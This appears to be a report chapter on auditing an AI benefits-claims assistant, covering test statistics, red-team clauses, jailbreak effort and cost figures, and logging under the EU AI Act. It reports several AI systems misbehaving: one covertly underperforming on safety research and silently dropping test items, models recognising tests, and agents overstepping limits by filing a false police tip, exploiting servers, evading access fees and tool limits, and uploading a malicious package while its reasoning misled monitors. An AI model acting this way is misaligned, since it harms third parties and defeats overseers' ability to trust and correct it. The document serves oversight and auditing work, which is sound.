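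Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weak points. This makes it a good way to find unreliable behaviour, but a poor estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is relevant to anyone buying an assistant that reads scanned payslips.

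Two assistants can have the same 3% rate of wrongful refusals but affect claimants differently. One might refuse the same 30 claims on every run, perhaps because all of them contain handwritten payslips. It would refuse those claimants again if they reapplied. The other might make its mistakes at random, so that any claim has about a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in five runs. The vendor needs to fix how the first assistant reads handwriting. For the second, running each claim several times and sending those with inconsistent results to a caseworker would catch many of the errors.

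A certificate should give more than an accuracy figure such as "97% accurate". It should name the version and setup tested, describe the claims in the test, and give the number of failures and trials and the confidence limit. It should also state separately how often the assistant was right on one run and how often it was right on every run of the same claim. For a test of dangerous abilities, it should describe the elicitation, so that readers know how hard the testers tried to draw out those abilities.

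### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Even a large, well-run test can mislead auditors if the system behaves differently during the test than in ordinary use. Developers and evaluators now have evidence that some frontier models do this.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. The technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the underlying code was identical and the researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so the gap is hard to attribute to task difficulty. Open refusals also explain little of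 the gap, since excluding them reduced it only from six percentage points to five.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically hiding its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The effect matters more to an auditor than the motive, because a tester who didn't know about the problem would have underestimated what the model could do. In some cases, the model also left out part of the test sample in a safety evaluation without clearly telling the researchers. Anyone who uses a model to help run an audit should therefore count the test items independently.

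Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that such recognition made its own tests of the model somewhat useless. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model's answers can also depend on who it believes the user is. Krywko reports that when the nonprofit Transluce varied this belief and kept the tasks the same, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company.

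Suppose a model behaves well in all 2,995 trials of a test. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher under test conditions. But if the model recognised the test, this result does not cover its behaviour elsewhere, and more trials of the same kind won't help. Similarly, if a model fails every task in a test of dangerous abilities, the auditor should report only that the testers did not bring out the ability, not that the model lacks it.

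Evidence from ordinary use can fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned. Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an auditor of a frontier model needs tests as well as samples from real use.

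The benefits assistant is an easier case because its test files are real closed claims that reach the model through the same screens and databases as new ones, so the model has few signs that it is being tested. If the auditor has caseworkers redo a random sample of live decisions and they find an error rate close to the test result, that is good evidence that the test was realistic.

### Records to request

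For each evaluation that supports a certificate, the auditor should request:

- the test plan, with its date and all later changes
- every test item, with its source and date, and a note of which items are variants of one another
- the answer key, the scoring rules and any disputes about them
- the versions of the model and its instructions, together with the tools, filters, memory settings and reasoning effort
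- a list of all runs, including abandoned and repeated ones, with the reason for each repeat
- full transcripts, and the result for each item on each run
- the scores from each grader, the sample that people graded, and the error rates calculated from it
- the calculation of the confidence limits, including the correlation it assumes
- the results of any search for test items in the training data, and scores on fresh items
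- for tests of dangerous abilities, a record of the elicitation, with the time and computing power spent and the score at each stage
- any signs that the model recognised the test or held back, and what the testers did about them

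## Requiring red-teaming and judging whether it was adequate

An auditor can rerun an evaluation or repeat a red team's successful attack, but has no similar way to check a red team's report that it found nothing. The benefits assistant may be secure, or the testers may have been inexperienced, had only three days, or tested a chat window instead of the page where claimants upload documents.

A rule that requires red-teaming therefore has to fix the conditions of the search before it begins:

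| What to fix in advance | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Harms in scope | The team collects examples of rude language, and nobody tries to reach other people's records |
| Assumed adversary | The team imitates a careless claimant, although the real threat is an organised fraudster |
| Skills | Nobody on the team knows what a genuine payslip looks like |
| Independence | The vendor's friends avoid the parts they know to be weak |
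| Access | Testers spend a week guessing what the vendor could have told them in an hour |
| Hours and budget | "No failures found" turns out to mean one afternoon |
| What counts as success | The vendor and the team argue afterwards about whether a finding was real |
| Severity grades | Ten trivial findings bury a serious one |
| Repair and retest | The vendor blocks the exact letter the team used, and a reworded one still works |

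### Small failure rates and persistent attackers

Suppose each attempt to fool the assistant has a probability *p* = 0.1% of succeeding. A vendor could truthfully advertise that as 99.9% resistance. But the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 50% after 693 attempts and about 63% after 1,000.

A high refusal rate can still leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Against Sol, at least one success would be almost certain. These figures cover only the models'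 own refusals, not the separate filters and account monitoring that OpenAI adds.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, while one who sends the same letter 1,000 times may fail every time for the same reason.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how often the agency notices failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (*p*), and the agency notices 1% of failed attempts and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is *p* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.01)], or about 9%, however long the attacker keeps trying. A red team should therefore record which of its attempts the agency's staff or software noticed. Shutting attackers out is a weaker defence if 1,000 claimants each buy the same letter and upload it once, because the agency has to recognise the letter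 instead of the person.

### What the standards require so far

ISO/IEC is working on a standard for red-teaming, TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*), which will give guidance on identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and running assessments, and reporting the findings. It is a long way from publication, so nobody can yet certify a red team's work against it. The committee registered the project on 15 April 2025, and DIN still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026.

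The scope states that the ISO/IEC 29119 test process will be followed "as appropriate". ISO/IEC already applies this software-testing series to AI in TS 42119-2. In outline, testers plan, design the tests, prepare the environment and data, run the tests, report incidents and write a completion report. Most of this suits a red team. An auditor can check that the plan names an adversary, that the team worked on a proper test copy, and that every successful attack has an incident report.

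Test design is the step that fits red-teaming poorly. In ordinary testing, testers can write down each case and its expected result before they start, but a good red-teamer invents the next attack after seeing how the last one failed. A sensible compromise is to fix the plan and budget in advance, let the team design attacks as it goes, and require a record of every attempt. The words "as appropriate" allow this, but they also allow a vendor to skip whatever is inconvenient.

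A related document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*), covers benchmarking and red-teaming of systems that generate text. According to SmartCitiesWorld, Singapore proposed it and national bodies discussed it at a meeting there in April 2026. A working group has prepared a draft. The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so regulators who want a minimum number of hours will have to choose it themselves.

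Europe already has a finished security standard, EN 304 223, from the standards body ETSI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates from 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Much depends on whether a provision uses "shall", which makes it a requirement, or "should", which makes it a recommendation:

- Developers **shall** test every system they release as part of a security assessment.
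- Operators, such as the benefits agency, **shall** test before deployment, with the developer's support.
- Both **should** use independent security testers with relevant technical skills.
- Developers **should** treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

A vendor could therefore conform after its own staff had tested the assistant once. The introduction to EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), but the testing provisions do not mention red-teaming and specify no testing hours, attacks or pass mark. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers assessing conformance. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

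The agency can fix the worst of this cheaply by writing into its purchasing contract that both "shoulds" are "shalls".

### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has published the most useful figures. Its testers look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found one in every system tested. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, and SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* give later results for named models.

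| Testers | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| UK AISI | Another leading system, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Claude Fable 5, cyberattacks | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, then for multi-step tasks |
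| Bounty hunters | Claude Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| An outside team | Claude Fable 5 | 20 hours | Nothing |

The first two rows show a fortyfold improvement, but in one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, contrasted five hours of effort for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. A certificate that gives an effort figure therefore has to state which harm the figure applies to.

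UK AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on a hard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The vendor's switch to a more capable language model for the benefits assistant would therefore be no reason to skip red-teaming.

### Certifying the effort it takes

These results suggest that reporting how much work it took to break the system, or how much work failed to break it, is better than reporting that "the red team found nothing". Safes have been rated this way for decades. A TL-30 rating means that a safe resisted 30 minutes of attack with specified tools.

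The nonprofit FAR.AI measures how much it costs to jailbreak a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into components, built software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. Finding an attack that worked across every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

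A buyer can compare such a figure with what an attacker stands to gain. Spending $14,000 to win one $3,000 benefit claim would lose money, but an attacker who can sell the same false letter to 100 claimants could profit.

One objection is that the effort needed to jailbreak a system can fall quickly as attackers improve. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February UK AISI published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A certificate issued in January based on that red-teaming would have been badly out of date within weeks.

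I would still use the measure, because any security claim becomes outdated, and with this one we can at least measure by how much. The certificate should state the test date, the team and the tools, and the certifier should repeat the test at short intervals.

I worry more that jailbreaks can be reused. A burglar has to drill each safe separately, but once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs almost no effort, so the effort figure describes only the first discovery.

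The effort figure is also noisy. If break-in times varied like random waiting times, a single break after 7 hours would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. A vendor can also improve its figure by blocking more of everything. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious and accepted that they would stop some harmless requests. In the benefits assistant, a filter that discards suspicious letters could also discard an honest claimant's evidence, so any effort figure needs to be reported with a measure of wrongly blocked documents.

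### People, software and teams that disagree

Automated red-teaming software can make far more attempts than people and repeat them exactly after each update. Its attacks work better when it adapts them to the model's answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost always failed. The best adaptive method succeeded on about 900 requests (11.5%) with Opus 4.8. The highest success rate against Fable 5 was 6.1%.

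An automated test that uses only fixed attacks could therefore make either model look almost unbreakable. Human expertise still adds a lot. FAR.AI's headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Someone with experience of benefit claims would also know which forged letter a caseworker is likely to believe. A sensible approach is to use software to find the easy failures first and save the experts' time for the rest.

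Even capable teams reach different results. UK AISI got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in a few hours, although bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. FAR.AI found none either, but it mainly tested combinations of popular techniques, and possibly a later version of the safeguards. The teams were also looking for different things, since a jailbreak can be serious without being universal. An auditor should never average such results, because one team's success shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, even if four others found nothing.

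Disagreement between red teams can help estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose two teams work separately on the benefits assistant, one finds 10 weaknesses, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all weaknesses. Its 8 findings then imply a total of about 20, of which the two teams together have found 14. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If the lists barely overlap, the vendor still has much more work to do.

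### Arguments about success, severity and repair

Fable 5 also shows that without agreed definitions, people can dispute whether a model has been jailbroken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had also succeeded. Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls in June 2026.

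Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and did so after the government had acted.

CNAS proposes grading a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. Anthropic has drafted a similar five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks. Assessors add up scores on four questions, and the total sets a grade that they may raise but not lower. I like this rule because it stops a developer from talking assessors into a lower grade.

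A jailbreak's grade depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest grade. That is reasonable for cyberattacks but a poor fit for the benefits assistant, because a leaked medical file harms the claimant just as much when other products leak too.

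Auditors should be as sceptical of a reported fix as of red-teaming that finds no problems. Anthropic reports that a new filter blocks the technique from the June report in over 99% of cases. If each attempt still had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. A filter may also block the reported wording but miss variations of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a better routine, in which the company retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier periods and also runs new automated attacks.

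### What to publish

Attackers could use a full red-team report as instructions. The public can judge the red-teaming without the full report if it knows the threat tested, who was on the team, what access they had, how many hours they spent, how many failures they found at each grade and the state of repairs. The prompts and documents that worked should go only to the vendor, the certifier and the agency. If an attack might also work on other products, it should stay confidential even after the repair, and the team should warn the developers of those products.

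UK AISI did not name the two systems in its comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours. Withholding the names protects its working relationship with developers, but buyers cannot use a result that doesn't identify the systems. FAR.AI named all four models and held back some of its attacks. This seems the better compromise, and a certified product has to be named publicly.

The certifier can also publish a hash of the confidential report, of the same kind that identifies a tested model. An investigator could then confirm years later that nobody had changed the report.

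### A red-team clause for the benefits assistant

The threat here is a claim file that contains false documents. The figures are illustrative.

1. Harms: The team shall try to make the assistant recommend approval of an ineligible claim, recommend refusal of another person's valid claim, or retrieve another person's data.
2. Adversary: The adversary is a claimant, or someone who sells documents to claimants, and can upload 20 documents per claim. The documents may contain false facts or hidden instructions. The adversary sees only the agency's decision letters.
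3. Team: The auditor shall appoint at least four people who meet its own independence rules. Together they shall have experience of attacking language models, deciding benefit claims, detecting forged documents and testing database permissions.
4. Access: The vendor shall supply a test copy of the complete assistant, with invented claimants. The team shall see its drafts, its database calls and the vendor's instructions to the model.
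5. Effort: The team shall spend at least 200 hours on attacks by hand over at least 20 working days. It shall also run at least 10,000 automated attempts with software that adapts to the assistant's responses.
6. Success: An attack succeeds if it causes a harm in point 1 once and an experienced caseworker confirms this. The team shall then try it on 100 other claims to estimate how often it works.
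7. Severity: A failure is critical if it exposes another person's data or works on more than half of those 100 claims. It is high if it works on 1 to 50 of them, and medium if it works on none. The team shall record as low any attack that alters a draft without causing a harm in point 1.
8. Repair and retest: The vendor shall repair all critical and high failures. For each one, the same team shall make 1,000 attempts using the original attack and at least 20 variants, and the failure stays open if any attempt succeeds. The team shall also spend 40 hours looking for new attacks. The vendor shall rerun retired claims to show that wrongful refusals remain within the limit.
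9. Reporting: The team shall record every attempt, including failures. The auditor shall publish a one-page result.
10. Repetition: The auditor shall repeat the exercise every year, and before the vendor changes the language model or gives the assistant access to another database.

Point 4 gives the team more information than fraudsters have. This partly makes up for the team having only a month to learn how the assistant behaves, when fraudsters can spend years.

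### A one-page result

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits assistant, version 4.2, complete test copy |
| Threat | False documents in a claim file |
| Dates | 1–26 February 2027; retest 15–19 March 2027 |
| Team | Four people appointed by the auditor, with no ties to the vendor or agency and all the skills in point 3 |
| Access | Drafts, database calls and the vendor's instructions |
| Effort | 212 hours by hand and 14,000 automated attempts; 40 more hours in the retest |
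| Critical failures | One, found after 31 hours: a document made the assistant open another claimant's file. After the repair, 0 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Closed. |
| High failures | Two, the first found after 9 hours: documents led to approval of ineligible claims. After the repairs, 0 of 1,000 attempts succeeded for one and 15 of 1,000 for the other. One closed, one open. |
| Other failures | Three medium, five low |
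| Effect of repairs | Wrongful refusals rose from 2.9% to 3.0%; the limit is 3% |
| Conclusion | The assistant does not yet meet the clause, because one high failure is open |
| Limits | Other attacks may exist. The result applies to this version, team and period. |

The vendor's repair stops 98.5% of attempts, but if 100 claimants bought the false document, the chance that at least one would get a recommendation for approval is about 78%. The time spent testing also matters, because a team that had stopped after 24 hours would have reported a problem with approvals and missed the leak of other people's files.

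## Requiring logs and checking them

The red team tests a copy of the benefits assistant with invented claimants, so the agency and its auditor depend on the log to learn what the assistant did with a real person's claim. If a field was not recorded when the assistant handled the claim, they cannot add it once the claimant appeals.

### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the text, which requires the system to record events relevant to three purposes:

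- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or intended purpose)
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events or the details to record, so the vendor works out for itself what serves these purposes. Remote biometric identification is the exception. The log of such a system must contain at least:

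- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use this list to find out who confirmed the match. The list covers inputs only when they produce a match, so the system need not keep records of the many passers-by who matched nobody. But an auditor therefore cannot use the required records to measure how often the system missed someone in the database. The list also omits the software version, which an auditor would need to tell whether an update caused a run of false matches.

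Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page explains. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, again only for logs under their control.

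Whichever party runs the assistant, the vendor or the agency, will hold most of the logs. The company that trained the underlying model may have the only full copy of the model's reasoning, but neither article requires that company to keep it, because the company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant. The purchasing contract should therefore specify who keeps each log. Otherwise the vendor and the agency may each assume that the other has it.

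### The two logging standards

Two standards should supply much of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to build logging into any AI system, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft for companies that must comply with the Act.

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* reproduces the opening pages of the 2025 draft of the international standard. The draft sorts the events that trigger a record into three groups:

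- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of an attack or unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and model drift (a gradual change in how well the model works)
- **Human oversight:** interventions by people

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the draft, describes what each record must contain. Error records must include the error's severity, the operation that failed, any retries and how the system recovered. Records also need times, identifiers for the components involved and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

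The draft requires long-term storage, with secure backups, only for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes. The organisation must set rules on who can read, write or delete them. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. A reluctant vendor could use the deletion condition against an auditor, who has to keep evidence for as long as the certificate is valid. To settle this, the audit contract should state how long the auditor needs the logs.

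The draft does not prescribe a log format, although an annex includes a sample structure. A standard for every kind of AI system probably has to be this flexible, but auditors will have to learn each vendor's format. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An auditor should therefore ask when the vendor last changed its list of recorded events, and why.

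prEN 18229-1 is closer to the Act. According to VDE, it requires providers to use their risk management to decide which events to log, and it covers monitoring by both providers and deployers, the logging information in the instructions for use, and the special rules for remote biometric identification. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with implementation. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that this division follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid duplicate work. The international standard supplies the technical foundation. The European one adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act, and the presumption of conformity depends on that mapping.

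The vendor of the benefits assistant would use prEN 18229-1 to work out that a misread payslip can cost a claimant money, so the log must capture the figures the assistant reads. It would then use ISO/IEC 24970 to design the records and their storage. But if the vendor overlooks a risk, it will probably not log the events that would reveal it.

When Smith wrote in June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment and vote. DIN now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards lists the publication date of that version as June 2027, less than six months before the logging duties start to apply to systems like the benefits assistant. The Commission has cited neither standard in the Official Journal, so following them does not yet give a presumption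 of conformity.

### What to record when an AI system acts

A simple chatbot's log can be a list of questions and answers. The benefits assistant is an AI agent, so it also takes actions, such as searching databases. Its log has to include those actions and their results.

The system should record each language model call, database lookup and human decision separately as it happens, and link the records by claim number. Caseworkers often act hours after the assistant does. If their decision goes into a new record instead of overwriting the old one, the auditor can still see what the assistant first recommended.

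The records for one claim might contain:

| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 May 2027, 10:14:07 to 10:14:52 | To put events in order and match them with other systems' records |
| Version | Assistant 4.3, with the exact release of the language model and its settings | To link a fault to an update |
| Instructions | Fingerprint of the vendor's instruction file | To detect a change that did not get a new version number |
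| Inputs | Claim form, two payslips and a medical letter, each with a fingerprint; pay read from the payslips as €2,150 a week | To check what the assistant read against the documents |
| Tool calls | Earnings lookup for this claimant, January to April; result: €2,150 a month | To find lookups of the wrong person, and results the assistant ignored |
| Errors | First lookup timed out after 10 seconds; second attempt succeeded | To separate technical faults from bad decisions |
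| Output | Draft refusal, with its full text: income above the limit | To review the recommendation and its reasons |
| Human intervention | Caseworker 17 opened the payslips at 10:31 and changed the draft to approval at 10:34; reason: "pay is monthly" | To judge whether people catch mistakes |

The auditor can easily see from this log that the assistant mistook monthly pay for weekly pay and then ignored a database result that should have corrected the error. If the log contained only the output, the auditor would know that a caseworker had overruled a refusal, but not what the vendor had to fix. The explanation in the draft is weaker evidence than the figures and lookups, because it may not be the real reason for the refusal.

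Some of these fields are useless without other records. For example, a fingerprint of the instructions can confirm that a file is the right one, but only if the vendor has kept the file. The appliedAI Institute also recommends giving each dataset and training run its own identifier, which would let an investigator trace a faulty version back to its training data. The model's developer would have most of those records for the benefits assistant.

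Vendors are most likely to neglect the row on human intervention. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a caseworker might sign 60 drafts in an hour without opening a document, and a log that omits human actions would show 60 decisions made under human supervision.

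The argument is open to dispute as a reading of the law. Article 12 expressly requires a record of the people involved only for remote biometric identification, so a vendor could reply that legislators would have required such records for other systems if they had wanted them. But the argument is convincing as advice on what to log. Monitoring is one of the purposes in Article 12, and the agency cannot monitor the assistant properly without knowing whether anyone checks the drafts.

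### Are any records missing?

Once the auditor knows what the log should contain, they check first for missing records and then for altered ones. They read a sample only after both checks, because a session that was never logged cannot appear in the sample.

To find missing records, the auditor needs a count from somebody who does not control the log. Suppose the model's developer billed the vendor for 120,000 model calls in May, and the assistant's log contains 118,800. The log is missing 1,200 calls, or 1%.

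There may be an innocent explanation, such as the vendor's engineers using the same account for testing, or the two companies ending the month in different time zones. The auditor should match the calls by identifier to see which are missing. Matching also catches errors that cancel out in the totals, such as 500 missing calls and 500 duplicates.

A gap of 1% can greatly distort the error rate if the missing calls are not typical. Suppose the log contains 600 failed calls, an error rate of about 0.5%. If the logging software stops whenever the assistant crashes, all 1,200 missing calls may have failed. The true error rate would then be 1.5% (1,800 failures in 120,000 calls), about three times the rate in the log.

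The bill covers only one account with one developer, so the auditor should compare other counts too. The agency knows how many claims it decided with the assistant's help. The earnings database should have its own record of every lookup, which would reveal any the assistant made that are missing from its log.

The auditor can test the logs directly by sending a few invented claims through the live system. The auditor makes one lookup fail, has a caseworker overrule one draft, and then checks that the log contains both events with all their details.

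### Has anyone changed the records?

A vendor facing a lawsuit might be tempted to change a draft refusal in the log to an approval. The hash, which can identify a tested model by its fingerprint, can also expose this kind of edit if the logging software chains the records together:

1. The software writes record 1 and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It copies that fingerprint into record 2, then calculates the fingerprint of record 2, including the copied one.
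3. It continues in the same way, so each fingerprint depends on every record before it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the vendor's control, such as the agency, who stores it with the time of receipt.
5. The auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the results with the stored fingerprints.

If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 501. They could recalculate record 501 and everything after it to make the chain look intact, but the later fingerprints would differ from those the agency received. Step 4 is therefore essential, because a vendor that holds the only copy of the chain can rewrite all of it. Even with step 4, the vendor has up to an hour to alter the newest records before the agency receives their fingerprint.

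Chaining protects only the records that the software creates. If the assistant looks up a neighbour's file and the software never records it, the records before and after the lookup still link together, and the auditor's recalculation finds nothing wrong. The same is true if the software writes a false record. To find such events, the auditor needs the earnings database's own record of lookups, or the invented claims.

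### What happened in the sessions?

The auditor can now read a random sample of sessions, each covering the assistant's work on one claim. By the formula used for clean test trials, 598 sessions give a 95% chance of including at least one event that occurs in 0.5% of sessions:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.95

Reviewers can miss a problem even when the sample includes it. If they recognise only half of the problems they read, they need 1,197 sessions for the same 95% chance. The auditor can measure the share they recognise by mixing sessions with known faults into the sample without telling the reviewers.

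Reading a random sample is a poor way to find very rare events, because an auditor would have to read about 300,000 sessions to be reasonably sure of seeing something that happens in one session in 100,000. Software should search the complete log for these events instead, for example by checking whether each database lookup was for the person whose claim was open. But software finds only the patterns that somebody thought to search for, so the auditor still needs the random sample to find other problems.

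### A stored log that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was in an automated test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly selected webpages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip described seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. The website marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators.

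Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police had not known about the tip until then, but found it in the website's records. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic quoted the tip in its October report, so a record of it evidently existed, but no review found it for ten weeks. The AI Act's logging rules did not apply to this test. Even if a six-month storage rule did apply, a company could take ten weeks to notice such an event and still comply.

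Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a tip that ended up as spam, although the website's filter, not Anthropic, stopped it.

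Anthropic's earlier search for more serious incidents shows how hard it is to review logs on this scale. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It found these transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR to investigate.

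A company that deleted its transcripts after exactly six months would have lost the evidence of that fourth incident before anyone looked for it. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. An auditor could test such a search by comparing the transcripts it covered with a separate list of all test runs.

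Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but people could have read only a tiny fraction of the flagged transcripts, so the result depends on how well Claude reviewed them.

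A model's own explanations can mislead such a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the most worrying of these incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitors. Reviewers, human or automated, should therefore look first at a list of the model's actions without its explanations, because the upload was real whatever the model wrote about it.

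Some actions are too harmful to leave for a later review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The benefits assistant could have a similar check that blocks any lookup of a person unconnected with the open claim.

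A rule on logs should therefore set deadlines for reviewing them as well as for storing them. The agency could require software to check every lookup daily, and a person to examine anything suspicious within two working days. The rule should also set a separate deadline for notifying affected parties. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after the October report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

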